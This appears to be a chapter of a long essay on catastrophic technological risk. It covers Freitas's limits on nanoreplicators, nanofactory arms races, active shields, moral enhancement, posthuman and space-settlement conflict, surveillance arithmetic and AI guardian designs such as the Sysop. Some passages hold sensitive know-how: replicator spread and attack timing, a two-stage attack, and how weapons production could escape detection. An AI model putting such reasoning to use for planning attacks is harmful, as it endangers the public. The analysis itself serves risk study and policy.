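A population can keep doubling like this only if it has enough food and energy and a way to lose heat. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* ("ecophagy" means eating the ecosystem), worked out how much these needs would slow replicators down. He took 100 seconds as a reasonable minimum copying time. At that speed, replicators could consume the biosphere in about 10,000 seconds, or under three hours, if nothing else held them back.

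Ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while existing nanomachine designs need at least 100,000. Replicators would therefore attack living things, which provide both carbon and fuel.

**Materials.** Living things contain plenty of carbon but little of some other elements that these replicator designs use. A shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. A determined designer could probably reduce the need for scarce elements, so this limit is weak.

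**Spread.** Replicators released by accident in one place and carried by the wind would take about a month to cover the Earth. In a planned attack that released them at a million evenly spaced sites, they would take only 40 minutes.

Freitas considers **waste heat** a tighter limit. He assumes that rearranging living matter into machines would release about 100 million joules per kilogram. Converting the whole biosphere would then release roughly as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a month. If the final doubling took 12 days, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water, cooking the living matter the replicators feed on. To keep the warming to about 4°C, they would have to spread the conversion over about 20 months.

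Fast replicators would therefore give off detectable heat, and Freitas thinks even the 20-month version would attract attention early enough for a defence. Even slower ones might escape thermal detection, but they would take many years. They would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimates would require consuming between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year.

The heat limit depends on how much heat the machines release. If they released only 0.1 million joules per kilogram, the final doubling could finish in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water. Freitas knew of no design that came close to this, but Drexler had argued that it was possible in theory.

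One of Freitas's scenarios also fits badly with his conclusion that early detection would always be possible. Airborne replicators might use sunlight for energy and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide, nitrogen and water vapour. A single machine could multiply enough to block out the Sun in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would first detect the replicators when they covered about 1% of the sky, 3.5 hours before they covered all of it. Dust monitors that could detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final mass would give about 14 hours' warning at the same growth rate. Freitas's proposed defence, a fleet of tiny machines trailing nets through the atmosphere, would need about 24 hours for a single sweep. The replicators would multiply more slowly once the sky was dark, so the nets could still catch up, but only if somebody had built them beforehand.

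Freitas stresses that such a machine would be very difficult to design. His analysis makes an unstoppable accident look unlikely, but it is much less reassuring about an attacker who has studied the same limits.

### Factories that cannot run wild

Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), arguing that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators at all. Drexler summarises their case in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), saying that systems that do not replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient.

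A replicator in the wild would have to find food, break it down, protect itself from the weather and carry instructions for making a complete copy. A desktop nanofactory would need none of this machinery because it could receive purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. It could still build the parts of a second factory, so production could grow exponentially, but a factory without supplies would stop.

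If this is right, grey goo could hardly arise by accident from ordinary manufacturing. Somebody would have to design it on purpose, with great effort and little commercial reward. Phoenix and Drexler worried much more about people using nanofactories to make non-replicating weapons in enormous quantities. Drexler complained that fear of grey goo had distracted people from strategic competition involving such weapons. Peterson and colleagues likewise expect deliberate abuse to be more dangerous than accidents.

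Some people want mass destruction, and an apocalyptic group would not care that destructive replicators had no commercial use. Freitas describes a two-stage attack in which replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. The main protection would be the difficulty of designing them, and that protection would weaken if software could do the engineering.

### Why the weapons could destabilise states

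*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message in an online discussion of Freitas's paper, predicts that the first military products would be much better jet fighters, followed by nuclear weapons in bulk. The world would have to survive these before anyone could fill the air with replicators. Clarke and Whittlestone mention cheaper drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A bomb-maker would still need uranium, because a nanofactory could not turn one element into another, but could enrich it in a smaller, cheaper plant.

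Production could also be extremely fast. If each nanofactory could build another in a day, one would become about 1,000 in ten days and a billion in thirty, as long as supplies lasted. An inspector's report could be out of date within a week. A five-day lead, which means almost nothing in ordinary manufacturing, would give one rival state 32 times as many factories as the other on any given day.

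Peterson and colleagues also expect current monitoring methods to miss the weapons. Satellites can detect much of a nuclear programme, but a small laboratory could develop nanotechnological weapons with general-purpose equipment. Power consumption could help inspectors detect large-scale production. At Freitas's figure of 100 million joules per kilogram, making a million tonnes of military equipment would use the output of three large nuclear reactors for about a year, which would be hard to hide. But making a million one-kilogram drones would use only what one reactor produces in 28 hours.

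A government would therefore learn less from counting weapons than it does today. Nuclear treaties limit warheads and missiles, which are slow to build. A state with nanofactories might own few weapons and still be able to produce a huge arsenal from designs stored on a computer. It could let inspectors see its factories, but it would struggle to prove that it had no hidden copy of a design, so cautious rivals would assume that it had one.

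Engineers could prepare those designs long before anyone could build them, because they can simulate molecular machines. Drexler calls this "design-ahead". Peterson and colleagues favour it for planning defences but recognise that it also helps attackers. The first state to get a working factory could already have weapons designs ready. Rivals would then face the same pressure to attack as in Bostrom's safe first strike scenario. Peterson and colleagues call this pressure a "Hobbesian Trap" and admit that they see no simple answer.

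The danger would be smaller if the technology arrived gradually, because rivals could stay roughly level. Existing nuclear forces would also keep deterring an attack until the new weapons could find and destroy them. But neither side could safely ignore the technology. In his exchange with Smalley, Drexler wrote that failing to develop it in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament. If governments reason the same way, they will race to develop it.

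### How an active shield would work

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed an active shield, a network of devices that would find and disable hostile nanomachines, much as an immune system deals with germs.

The shield would first have to detect dangerous replicators. Freitas suggests using infrared satellites to look for unexplained heat and constantly sampling soil, sea and air. Tiny machines could also inspect living cells directly. He calculates that checking every non-bacterial cell on Earth once a year would take about 10^21 machines. Together they would fill about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 billion watts, around 0.1% of the power people generated in 2000.

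It would then have to identify what it had found. This may be the hardest part, because the world is full of harmless small objects. A cubic metre of air over a residential part of a city contains about 60 million dust particles. Freitas's cell inspectors would examine 10^19 cells every second. Even one false alarm per trillion inspections would mean 10 million false alarms a second. The machines would need time to confirm each finding before they acted.

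Disabling a replicator should take less effort than building one, because a defender only has to break or enclose it and does not have to reproduce. The outcome then depends on how quickly each side works. Suppose replicators copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, and a defender of the same size takes ten seconds to find and disable one. Defenders with 1% of the replicators' total mass could stop them from increasing. If finding and disabling each one took 10,000 seconds, the defenders would need ten times the replicators' mass.

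Finally, the shield would have to repair itself, because its machines would wear out and attackers would try to destroy them. Freitas prefers defenders that cannot copy themselves, so factories would have to build and replace them. Self-copying defenders could recover from losses much faster, but a fault in them could cause the disaster they were meant to prevent. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised this objection in 2000, fearing that an active shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world.

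### Who would install it, and who would control it

An active shield would do little unless it was ready before the attack. In Freitas's scenario of replicators in the air, nobody could design, build and distribute the defences in the few hours available. Governments would therefore have to spread the defensive machines around the world while the threat was still hypothetical, and persuade people to accept them in their homes and perhaps their bodies.

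A rival state might also see the shield as a weapon. Machines that can enter any territory and disable hostile equipment might be able to disable a national army too, and an outsider could not tell what they would do from their size or number. Even a purely defensive shield could weaken a rival's deterrent and tempt the rival to attack first, as a nearly finished guardian could.

Whoever controlled the shield would have enormous power. Peterson and colleagues accept that a complete system would create an "effective monopoly of force". They want its designers to publish the plans, its machines to monitor each other, and many states to deploy it at the same time, so that nobody has to trust a single institution. But these safeguards would not remove the incentive to cheat, because a state that completed its share early could use it before the others were ready.

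A working shield would therefore be a guardian for one technology. It could be narrower than an AI guardian, because it would need to detect only dangerous machines, not people's plans. It might also protect against engineered germs. Peterson and colleagues point out that advanced nanotechnology could carry out any biological attack, so a world safe from nanotechnological attacks would also be safe from biological ones. But a shield that detected only microscopic machines would not stop a nuclear missile or a swarm of ordinary drones, which nanofactories could also produce.

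### Joy's call to relinquish the technology

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy concluded that the only realistic protection was to give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Hughes (2007) reports in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

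Joy had in mind the precedent of biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning the weapons. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for years after signing it.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Freitas and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, argues that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. They say a ban would not stop the research and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences. The Soviet programme supports their claim that some governments would cheat. Freitas and Merkle have a strong interest in the outcome, since both co-wrote the Ottawa papers.

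Their argument is weaker while the work remains difficult. Placing a few atoms currently takes specially made molecules, an ultra-high vacuum and, in most experiments, temperatures near absolute zero. Few laboratories can do this, so governments could watch them fairly easily. A ban could gain time even if it eventually failed. The claim about defences also assumes that more research would help defenders at least as much as attackers, and the Hobbesian Trap is a reason to doubt that.

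A broad ban has a different problem, because nobody knows which research to prohibit. Level 1 includes much of modern chemistry and medicine, and the Ottawa researchers hope their methods will lead to faster and more efficient electronics. Stopping all such work would give up large benefits to prevent only a possible danger that is still several steps away.

In 2000, Freitas proposed a much narrower ban, an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that can forage for themselves. Researchers could still study them in computer simulations. If Phoenix and Drexler are right, industry would lose almost nothing by agreeing, much as biologists lost little by abandoning mirror life. The moratorium would reduce the risk of grey goo, but nanofactories, which could produce weapons, would remain legal.

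## Enhanced people and posthuman minds as possible attackers

Every attacker so far has been an ordinary human or a group of humans. A defence designed for them might fail against a posthuman, a person or descendant of people whose abilities far exceed those of anyone alive today. Posthumans might come from changes to the body and brain, or from mind uploading, a hypothetical process of scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind as software. Nobody has uploaded a human mind or made anyone posthuman, so there is no direct evidence of how such beings would behave. Arguments about them rest on theory, analogy and assumption.

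### Which parts of the hazard rate would change

Posthumans could change all five terms of the hazard rate.

| Change | What it could raise | What could limit the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | Capable actors, chance of success | Defenders become abler too |
| Copying of minds | Capable actors, chance of success | Screening one original covers all its copies |
| Faster thought | Attempts per year, share not intercepted | Physical work takes as long as before |
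| New motives | Share willing | Some new minds may be gentler than people |
| Distance in space | Share not intercepted | One attack reaches fewer people |

A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but physical work with cells and machines would take as long as before. Suppose an attack takes nine years of planning and one year of physical work. The faster mind would need about one year instead of ten, so it could make only about ten times as many attempts. Its speed might be a bigger advantage against the police. If officials took a day to approve a raid, it would have nearly three years of thinking time to prepare.

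For the same number of potential attackers, the risk of catastrophe can be lower if many of them are copies of each other. In the earlier worked example, 800,000 unrelated people could carry out an attack and one in a million of them was willing, which gave a 55% risk of catastrophe over a century. Suppose instead that the 800,000 are uploads, 800 copies of each of 1,000 people, and that copies always share their original's motives. The average number of willing attackers is still 0.8, but the chance that any of the 1,000 originals is willing is only 0.1%. If none is, no attack happens. If one is, all 800 copies are willing, enough for eight successful attacks a year. The risk over a century is therefore about 0.1%.

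This result assumes that motive doesn't affect who gets copied. But someone planning an attack would have a good reason to make copies, since the copies could share the work and would be unlikely to betray each other. A single willing upload with enough computing power could produce all 800 attackers. Controls on computing power and on the copying of minds would then matter more than the average character of uploads.

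Uploads might also have less to fear from carrying out an attack. Governments hold back from biological weapons partly because a pathogen could spread to their own people, but it could not infect a mind running on a computer. An upload with a hidden backup might not fear execution. It would still need electricity and working hardware, so killing the people who maintain them could be suicidal.

### Persson and Savulescu on ultimate harm

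Cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other methods to improve abilities such as memory and reasoning, could become dangerous long before anyone was posthuman. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made this argument in 2008 and defended it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They argue that enhancement would speed up science, which is giving more people the means of mass killing, and that in a population of billions a few people will want to use them.

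The worst result would be "Ultimate Harm", which would make worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever. This is a much higher threshold than Bostrom's civilisational devastation. To reduce the risk, Persson and Savulescu want research into moral bioenhancement, meaning biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They think human morality evolved for small groups with simple tools, and that centuries of moral education have improved it far too slowly. In terms of the hazard rate, cognitive enhancement would raise the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe, and moral enhancement would lower the share willing to do so.

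Persson and Savulescu's argument relies on the claim that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. They also compare a life to a house of cards, because it depends on countless conditions and removing any one of them is enough to end it. Saving someone's life only temporarily secures one of those conditions.

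Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, finds it implausible that harming people is easier than benefiting them. In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people, and probably saved them all within minutes. Vaccines can save millions, and the eradication of smallpox keeps saving lives every year.

Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those people only because someone else had put them in danger. The final campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas spreading a disease takes less time and less medical knowledge.

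They are probably right about what one person can do on an ordinary day. But would-be attackers are a tiny minority, and everyone else can work together against them. If cognitive enhancement made four times as many people capable of an attack, the hazard rate would still fall as long as better defences cut each attack's chance of success to less than a quarter of what it was. Harris expects smarter scientists to produce vaccines and other antidotes in time. Neither side has measured whether enhancement would help defence more than attack, and the answer could differ between a virus and a bomb.

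Harris adds that stupidity and negligence may be as dangerous as malice. Cognitive enhancement might reduce those dangers, while moral enhancement would do little about them. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is also a problem, and say they never claimed that better morals would be enough.

The two sides are closer on policy than they first appear. Harris thinks Persson and Savulescu want to delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, and he objects that people would die of diseases that faster science could have cured. Persson and Savulescu deny wanting a delay, because the search for moral enhancement needs scientific progress. Gordon and Ragonese make the same argument against delay in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. The two sides still disagree about whether biological moral enhancement is possible and whether people should accept it.

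### The freedom to do wrong

Harris borrows a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings able to stand but "free to fall". He argues that there is no virtue in doing what you have to do, so an intervention that made wrongdoing impossible would also destroy the value of doing right. He says he would not want to give up freedom for survival.

Persson and Savulescu answer that kind and fair people already find some acts unthinkable, and nobody regards them as less free for it. Moral enhancement would make more people kind and fair in this way, and they would still act for reasons. If free will means that nothing fully determines a person's choices, no treatment could fully determine them either.

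This answer works better for a treatment that strengthens motives people already have than for one that blocks certain choices. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend even an imagined "God Machine" that prevents people from making atrocious decisions. They argue that it protects the victims.

Other philosophers find some force in Harris's objection but doubt how widely it applies. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, says that defenders of the objection still have to explain why the freedom to fall is worth more than people behaving well. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, accepts that changing people's emotions could restrict a valuable freedom, but concludes only that doing so would sometimes be wrong. If billions of people would otherwise die, their freedom counts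 too. The objection is therefore stronger against treating everyone to prevent a remote danger than against treating a few people who pose a serious one.

### Why treating most people might not be enough

Even if moral enhancement were acceptable, it might not provide much safety. With some Type-1 vulnerabilities, a single willing person could cause devastation, so Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives short of re-engineering human nature worldwide.

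A treatment that removed all desire to attack and reached 99% of the world's people would lower the risk as much as intercepting 99% of attacks, if would-be attackers were as likely as anyone else to accept it. That would help a great deal while few people had the skill to carry out an attack, but it would be far too little if everyone had it.

Even this is too hopeful for a voluntary programme, because those most determined to attack would be the least likely to take part. If all of them refused, treating everyone else would prevent no attacks. Harris quotes Persson and Savulescu's 2008 conclusion that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. But some authority would need powers close to a guardian's to enforce this on every person in every country.

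*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that such enhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious agent but worsen it from others. Greater altruism restrains violence only in people who think violence does more harm than good. For example, someone who believes that humanity inflicts unbearable suffering on animals might become more willing to attack people if their sympathy for animals grew stronger.

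### Bostrom on posthuman evolution

Posthumans could also destroy much of what people value without attacking anyone. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom explores what might happen if they competed freely for resources. Uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, so natural selection could change their population very quickly.

In one of his scenarios, uploads gradually hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs that do the work more efficiently. Those that hand over more outcompete the rest. Eventually no one conscious may be left, although the economy keeps growing and technology keeps improving.

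In another scenario, competition removes everything except work. Bostrom suggests that people enjoy art, humour and play partly because these once helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, for instance by showing off health and talent. Posthumans might have more direct ways to check each other's abilities. A mind that gave up such pleasures could then use more of its resources for growth.

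Even a small difference in growth rates would eventually matter. Suppose minds that keep some time for pleasure start with 99% of all resources and their holdings grow by 1% a year, while those of minds that only work grow by 2%. After 1,000 years, the first group would hold about 0.5% of all resources.

Bostrom proposes a singleton to prevent this. Such an authority could tax or restrict minds that gave up everything for growth, changing which kinds of mind did best. A smaller group that adopted the same rules alone would fall behind rivals that ignored them.

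An AI guardian that stopped only catastrophic misuse would not solve this problem, because nobody in these scenarios misuses a weapon. The guardian would have to control how minds reproduce and compete, which is a far wider power. A singleton may not be the only remedy, either. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure. In the example above, the minds that enjoy themselves still grow richer every year, so their shrinking share endangers them mainly if the others can take what they have or if resources run out.

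The scenarios also assume that consciousness and pleasure make a mind less competitive. Nobody knows whether an equally capable mind could exist without consciousness, and minds that enjoy their work might do it better. Bostrom's argument is a reason to worry about unlimited competition, but it is not enough to establish how that competition would end.

### Conflict between settlements in space

A singleton would become harder to maintain if posthumans, or ordinary people, settled in space. A radio message takes 3 to 22 minutes to get from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. A question sent to the star Epsilon Eridani would get no answer for about 21 years. Police on Earth could not stop an attack already under way there, and any guardian would have to let its local representatives act without asking permission.

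Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, argues that colonising space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Torres compares planets to islands, where animals from the same stock evolve into different species. Posthumans who could redesign themselves might diverge much faster. The settlements would then contain beings with unfamiliar motives and weapons, and no common authority would protect them from each other.

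*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains that Torres draws on international relations and the study of war to argue that the danger of catastrophic conflict calls for extreme caution. Hobbes thought that people with no power above them have reason to fear and attack each other. A thousand independent settlements would form almost 500,000 pairs of possible enemies, compared with 36 among today's nine nuclear states. Torres concludes that the longer humanity delays colonisation, the better. The supersingleton that Torres proposes for Earth would face the same communication delays.

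The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired the article, makes a broader case in his book *Dark Skies* for postponing space settlement for at least several centuries. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* lists the threats he expects from settlement, including wars between worlds, asteroids steered towards Earth, weaker arms treaties and hostile new human species. He also fears that pressure from settlements near Earth would encourage a totalitarian world government. Settlement could therefore increase the demand for a guardian on Earth and make it harder to extend that guardian's reach beyond Earth.

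An article in *The Space Review* disputes much of this. Defenders need only make an asteroid miss Earth, but an attacker would have to steer it very precisely, often years in advance. Anyone tracking asteroids would probably notice the change in time to respond. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide and aim. The article also criticizes Deudney for never quantifying his threats. A 2023 review of *Dark Skies*, by one of the space enthusiasts he opposes, finds little support for his prediction that his own policies would work better.

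The main reply is that dispersal protects humanity from any single catastrophe. Suppose there are ten self-sufficient settlements, each with an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century. The chance of losing all ten is one in 10 billion, but the chance of losing at least one is 65%. Dispersal can therefore make extinction far less likely and still leave disasters common.

This protection works against a pandemic or a nuclear war that stays on one planet, but does much less against an enemy that can travel between settlements, the kind of danger Torres and Deudney have in mind. The Space Review points out that an attacking force from the outer solar system might take years to arrive and be visible long before then. That would give its targets time to prepare, if they had weapons that could stop it.

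Delaying space colonization also has a downside, because it keeps humanity on one planet for longer. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's Hobbesian picture largely flawed and fears that such arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The better policy depends on whether the dangers that can travel between settlements are greater than those that dispersal would contain, and there is not yet any evidence to estimate either.

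### If enhancement stays modest

Perhaps nobody will ever upload a mind, and enhancement will bring only small gains in memory, concentration or intelligence. Fears about minds being copied or running a thousand times faster would then no longer apply, and neither would Bostrom's scenarios of competing uploads. Hostile human species could still evolve on distant planets, but only over a very long time. Ordinary people could fight wars between space settlements much sooner, though The Space Review expects even the first settlement to be many decades away.

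A weaker form of Persson and Savulescu's concern would remain. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and an attack requires a level found in one person in 10,000, which gives the 800,000 capable people in the worked example. If enhancement raised everyone's ability by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points on an IQ test, about 6.4 people in 10,000 would reach that level, some 5 million in all. If nothing else changed, the risk over a century would rise from 55% to more than 99%.

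Harris's reply would still hold too, because the number of people with an equally rare talent for designing vaccines would also grow by a factor of 6.4. And intelligence is not the main barrier to every attack. Even with enhancement, a novice would need laboratory practice to make a pathogen, and a physicist would need uranium to make a bomb.

Bostrom's doubts about changing motives do not depend on posthumans. Persson and Savulescu admit that moral bioenhancement is not imminent and may take too long to develop. Even if it arrived in time, a version that made most people slightly kinder would do little to stop the few who want to kill millions.

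## Preventive policing by states and by an AI guardian

If the wish to kill millions cannot be eliminated, preventing such killings requires stopping the people who have it before they act. A police force or an AI would have to do this in four stages: observing what people are doing, classifying it as harmless or dangerous, deciding how to respond, and intervening in time.

A plot slips through if any stage fails. If each stage worked 99% of the time, the whole system would stop 96% of plots. To stop 99%, each stage would have to work about 99.75% of the time. In the earlier example, when all 8,000 willing people had the skill to attack, the system had to stop 99.99% of plots to bring the risk back to its original level. To meet that target, each stage could fail only about once in 40,000 plots.

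### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his sketch of very intensive policing the High-tech Panopticon, after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

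If something looks suspicious, a human officer at a monitoring station watches the recording. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both people and AI monitor the officers for abuse. Encryption doesn't keep messages private, because the cameras can record the wearer's keyboard and screen.

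Bostrom calculates that governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of its GDP if the price fell to about $140 a person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

The number of officers needed depends on how often the AI refers people to them. If it referred each person once a year and each review took ten minutes, the work would occupy about 740,000 full-time officers, which the world could easily afford. If it referred everyone once a day, the work would require 270 million.

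Bostrom also suggests that the AI could send an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would see it only if at least ten of them wanted an investigation. Suppose each viewer has a 5% chance of finding an innocent scene suspicious and a 20% chance of recognising a real plot. If they judge independently, the vote would reject about 97% of false alarms and keep 99.8% of real plots. But they would all be watching the same recording, so a scene that misled one viewer would probably mislead others too.

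How well preventive policing works depends on the weapon. In the easy nukes story, someone with glass, metal and a battery might need only minutes to assemble a bomb, so help could arrive too late even if the system recognised the plot. A pathogen takes much longer to make, which gives the police time, but the work may look very much like vaccine research.

### Why false alarms outnumber plotters

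Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and over a year a detector flags 99.9% of them and 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Plotters | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,992 | 8 million |
| Not flagged | 8 | About 7.99 billion |

Innocent people outnumber plotters a million to one, so a detector that correctly classifies 99.9% of the people it examines would still give the police about 1,000 false alarms for every real plotter.

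Bostrom thinks that after an attack had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The detector could wrongly flag only 0.01% of people to reach that ratio, and governments would still imprison 800,000 innocent people. He also mentions a policy of imprisoning anyone with more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. A group of people with exactly that chance each would contain 99 innocent people for every plotter, so the two policies are about equally harsh.

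The number of false alarms per plotter rises as plotters become rarer. With 80 plotters instead of 8,000, the better detector would produce 10,000 false alarms for each one. Examining fewer people can reduce this number. In the original worked example, only 800,000 people could carry out an attack, and on average 0.8 of them were willing. Examining everyone on Earth would produce a million false alarms per plotter, while examining only the capable people would produce 100. This is another reason it matters so much whether a dangerous technique remains usable only by specialists.

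The 0.01% figure covers a whole year. A detector that screened everyone afresh each day at that error rate would raise 800,000 false alarms a day. To keep to 800,000 a year, it could wrongly flag an innocent person only once in 3.65 million daily screenings.

If investigators ran a second check that cleared 99% of the 8 million innocent people and mistakenly cleared 1% of the plotters, about ten innocent people would remain for each plotter. But the number of plotters who escaped would rise from 8 to 88. With easy nukes, they could ruin 88 cities. If the weapon were a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, any one of the original eight could cause a global catastrophe.

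The harm from false alarms depends on the response. Phoning one person in every thousand each year would be a minor nuisance, but imprisoning that many would be a terrible injustice. Bostrom mentions the milder options of barring people suspected on weak evidence from getting the necessary equipment, or requiring only people on a list of "heightened concern" to wear the tags. Tags for the 8 million people flagged in the example would cost about $1.1 billion a year, a thousandth of the price of tagging everyone.

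All these calculations assume the detector's accuracy. To confirm that it catches 99.9% of plotters, its designers would need to test it on thousands of real plotters, and hardly anyone has ever tried to destroy civilisation. They could use actors or simulations instead, but a real attacker might behave differently, especially after learning what the detector looks for.

The same arithmetic would apply to an AI guardian, but it would have the capacity to investigate each of the 8 million people as carefully as a good detective would. That would clear many of them, although no AI, however intelligent, can discover a plan that has left no evidence.

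### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen is horrified by the freedom tags, which remind him of the Stasi and the KGB. But he also asks whether someone could design a surveillance system that truly increased freedom. His "provably beneficial surveillance" would detect and suppress catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology.

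He means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs for the parts that allow them. He does not mean a proof that the whole system is safe, because no proof can cover everything that happens in the real world. For example, cryptographers might prove that a program comparing DNA orders with a list of pathogens reveals nothing about harmless orders, but they could not prove that an official would respond sensibly to a match.

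Nielsen draws some hope from technology companies. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, yet serious abuse of such information seems rare. He does not propose these companies as a model. The comparison is limited because Apple cannot imprison anyone, while a system that stopped attacks would need that kind of power or would have to work closely with people who had it.

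His better reason for hope is that designers have barely tried to build in safeguards. Most surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives, and face no effective competition. Bostrom suggests a similar approach, called "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must approve the system's operation and officials see only the information they need.

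Suppose five independent bodies must all approve an action, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. All five will be corrupt only once in 100,000 cases. But if each also has a 5% chance of failing to respond in an emergency, the system will fail to act in 23% of emergencies. Requiring only three approvals would reduce that to about 0.1%, but would raise the chance that corrupt bodies control the decision to about 0.9%. These figures would not hold if one government appointed all five bodies, because the bodies would no longer be independent.

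Nielsen offers this surveillance as an alternative to the search for provably safe AI, which protects people only if everyone who builds a superintelligence wants it to be safe. Surveillance could also find builders who don't. The proposal is still a research programme, and he has not worked out how to build such a system.

### Torres on the failing state

These proposals assume that states can still enforce their laws, which Torres doubts. Torres explains further in a Nautilus article, which begins with a scenario from *The Future of Violence* by Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum. A man in Nigeria tricks women and teenage girls into installing software that lets him spy on them, then blackmails them. In the real case, the culprit lived in California, and the FBI caught him. He might have escaped if he had lived in a country without the will or means to investigate him or hand him over.

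The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a far more violent example, in which drones an inch across each carry enough explosive to kill one person. He estimates that three lorries could bring 10 million of them to New York. Three people could write the program and launch them. If only a tenth of the drones killed someone, a million people would die.

Torres connects this to Hobbes's account of the state, in which people give up some freedom and the state in return protects them and acts as a neutral referee in their disputes. In the Nautilus article, Torres argues that the state can no longer keep its side of the bargain if anyone anywhere can attack anyone else. Torres therefore wants a new social contract with an AI-run supersingleton. If the AI governed fairly, people would not have to worry constantly about what it did with their data.

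The examples support a weaker conclusion than Torres's. The blackmailer would have escaped because police powers stop at borders. Governments could partly fix this by helping each other investigate and extradite criminals. Russell's attackers would need millions of drones and a great deal of explosive, and a government could control the sale of both. If there is a recipe that needs only common materials, it would support Torres's conclusion much better.

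Timing is also a problem, because somebody would have to build the supersingleton while states were losing control, yet a project of that size would probably need the protection of a strong state. The Nautilus article itself calls the idea "fantastical" and says that offensive technology might lag behind defences.

But an AI guardian could do some things that a state with good surveillance software could not. It could apply the same rules in every country and keep up with a posthuman mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a police officer. It could also restrain governments, a job Bostrom would give to global governance instead.

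### Four designs for an AI guardian

Proposals for AI guardians differ greatly in how much power they grant, and for how long. The High-tech Panopticon is included here for comparison.

| Design | Who decides | Powers | Limits | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech Panopticon | Human officers | Watches everyone; sends police or drones | Privacy filters; checks on officers | No fixed end |
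| Sysop | A superintelligence | Controls matter throughout the Solar System | Intervenes only to prevent serious harm to others | No fixed end |
| AI Nanny | An AI more intelligent than people | Worldwide surveillance; robots, vehicles and factories | Fixed goals; avoids acts that a strong majority would oppose | Up to 200 years |
| AI police | People using narrow AI | Finds and stops dangerous actors, above all builders of dangerous AI | Cannot improve itself | Temporary, with no set date |
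| God Machine | A computer | Reads and changes people's intentions | Blocks only grossly immoral acts | No fixed end |

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagines a "Sysop", a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He had in mind a future where trillions of minds run as software in independent communities, each with its own AI. If attack is easier than defence, these communities will be safe only until one of the AIs is an aggressor. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had a 5% chance of being an aggressor, the first 14 would more likely than not include at least one.

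If defence is easier than attack, the danger Yudkowsky sees is instead that a ruler could torture vast numbers of minds behind walls nobody could break. In his view, a single underlying system, the Sysop, would prevent both dangers. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but if they tried to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the Sysop would refuse the command, much as a computer reports an illegal operation.

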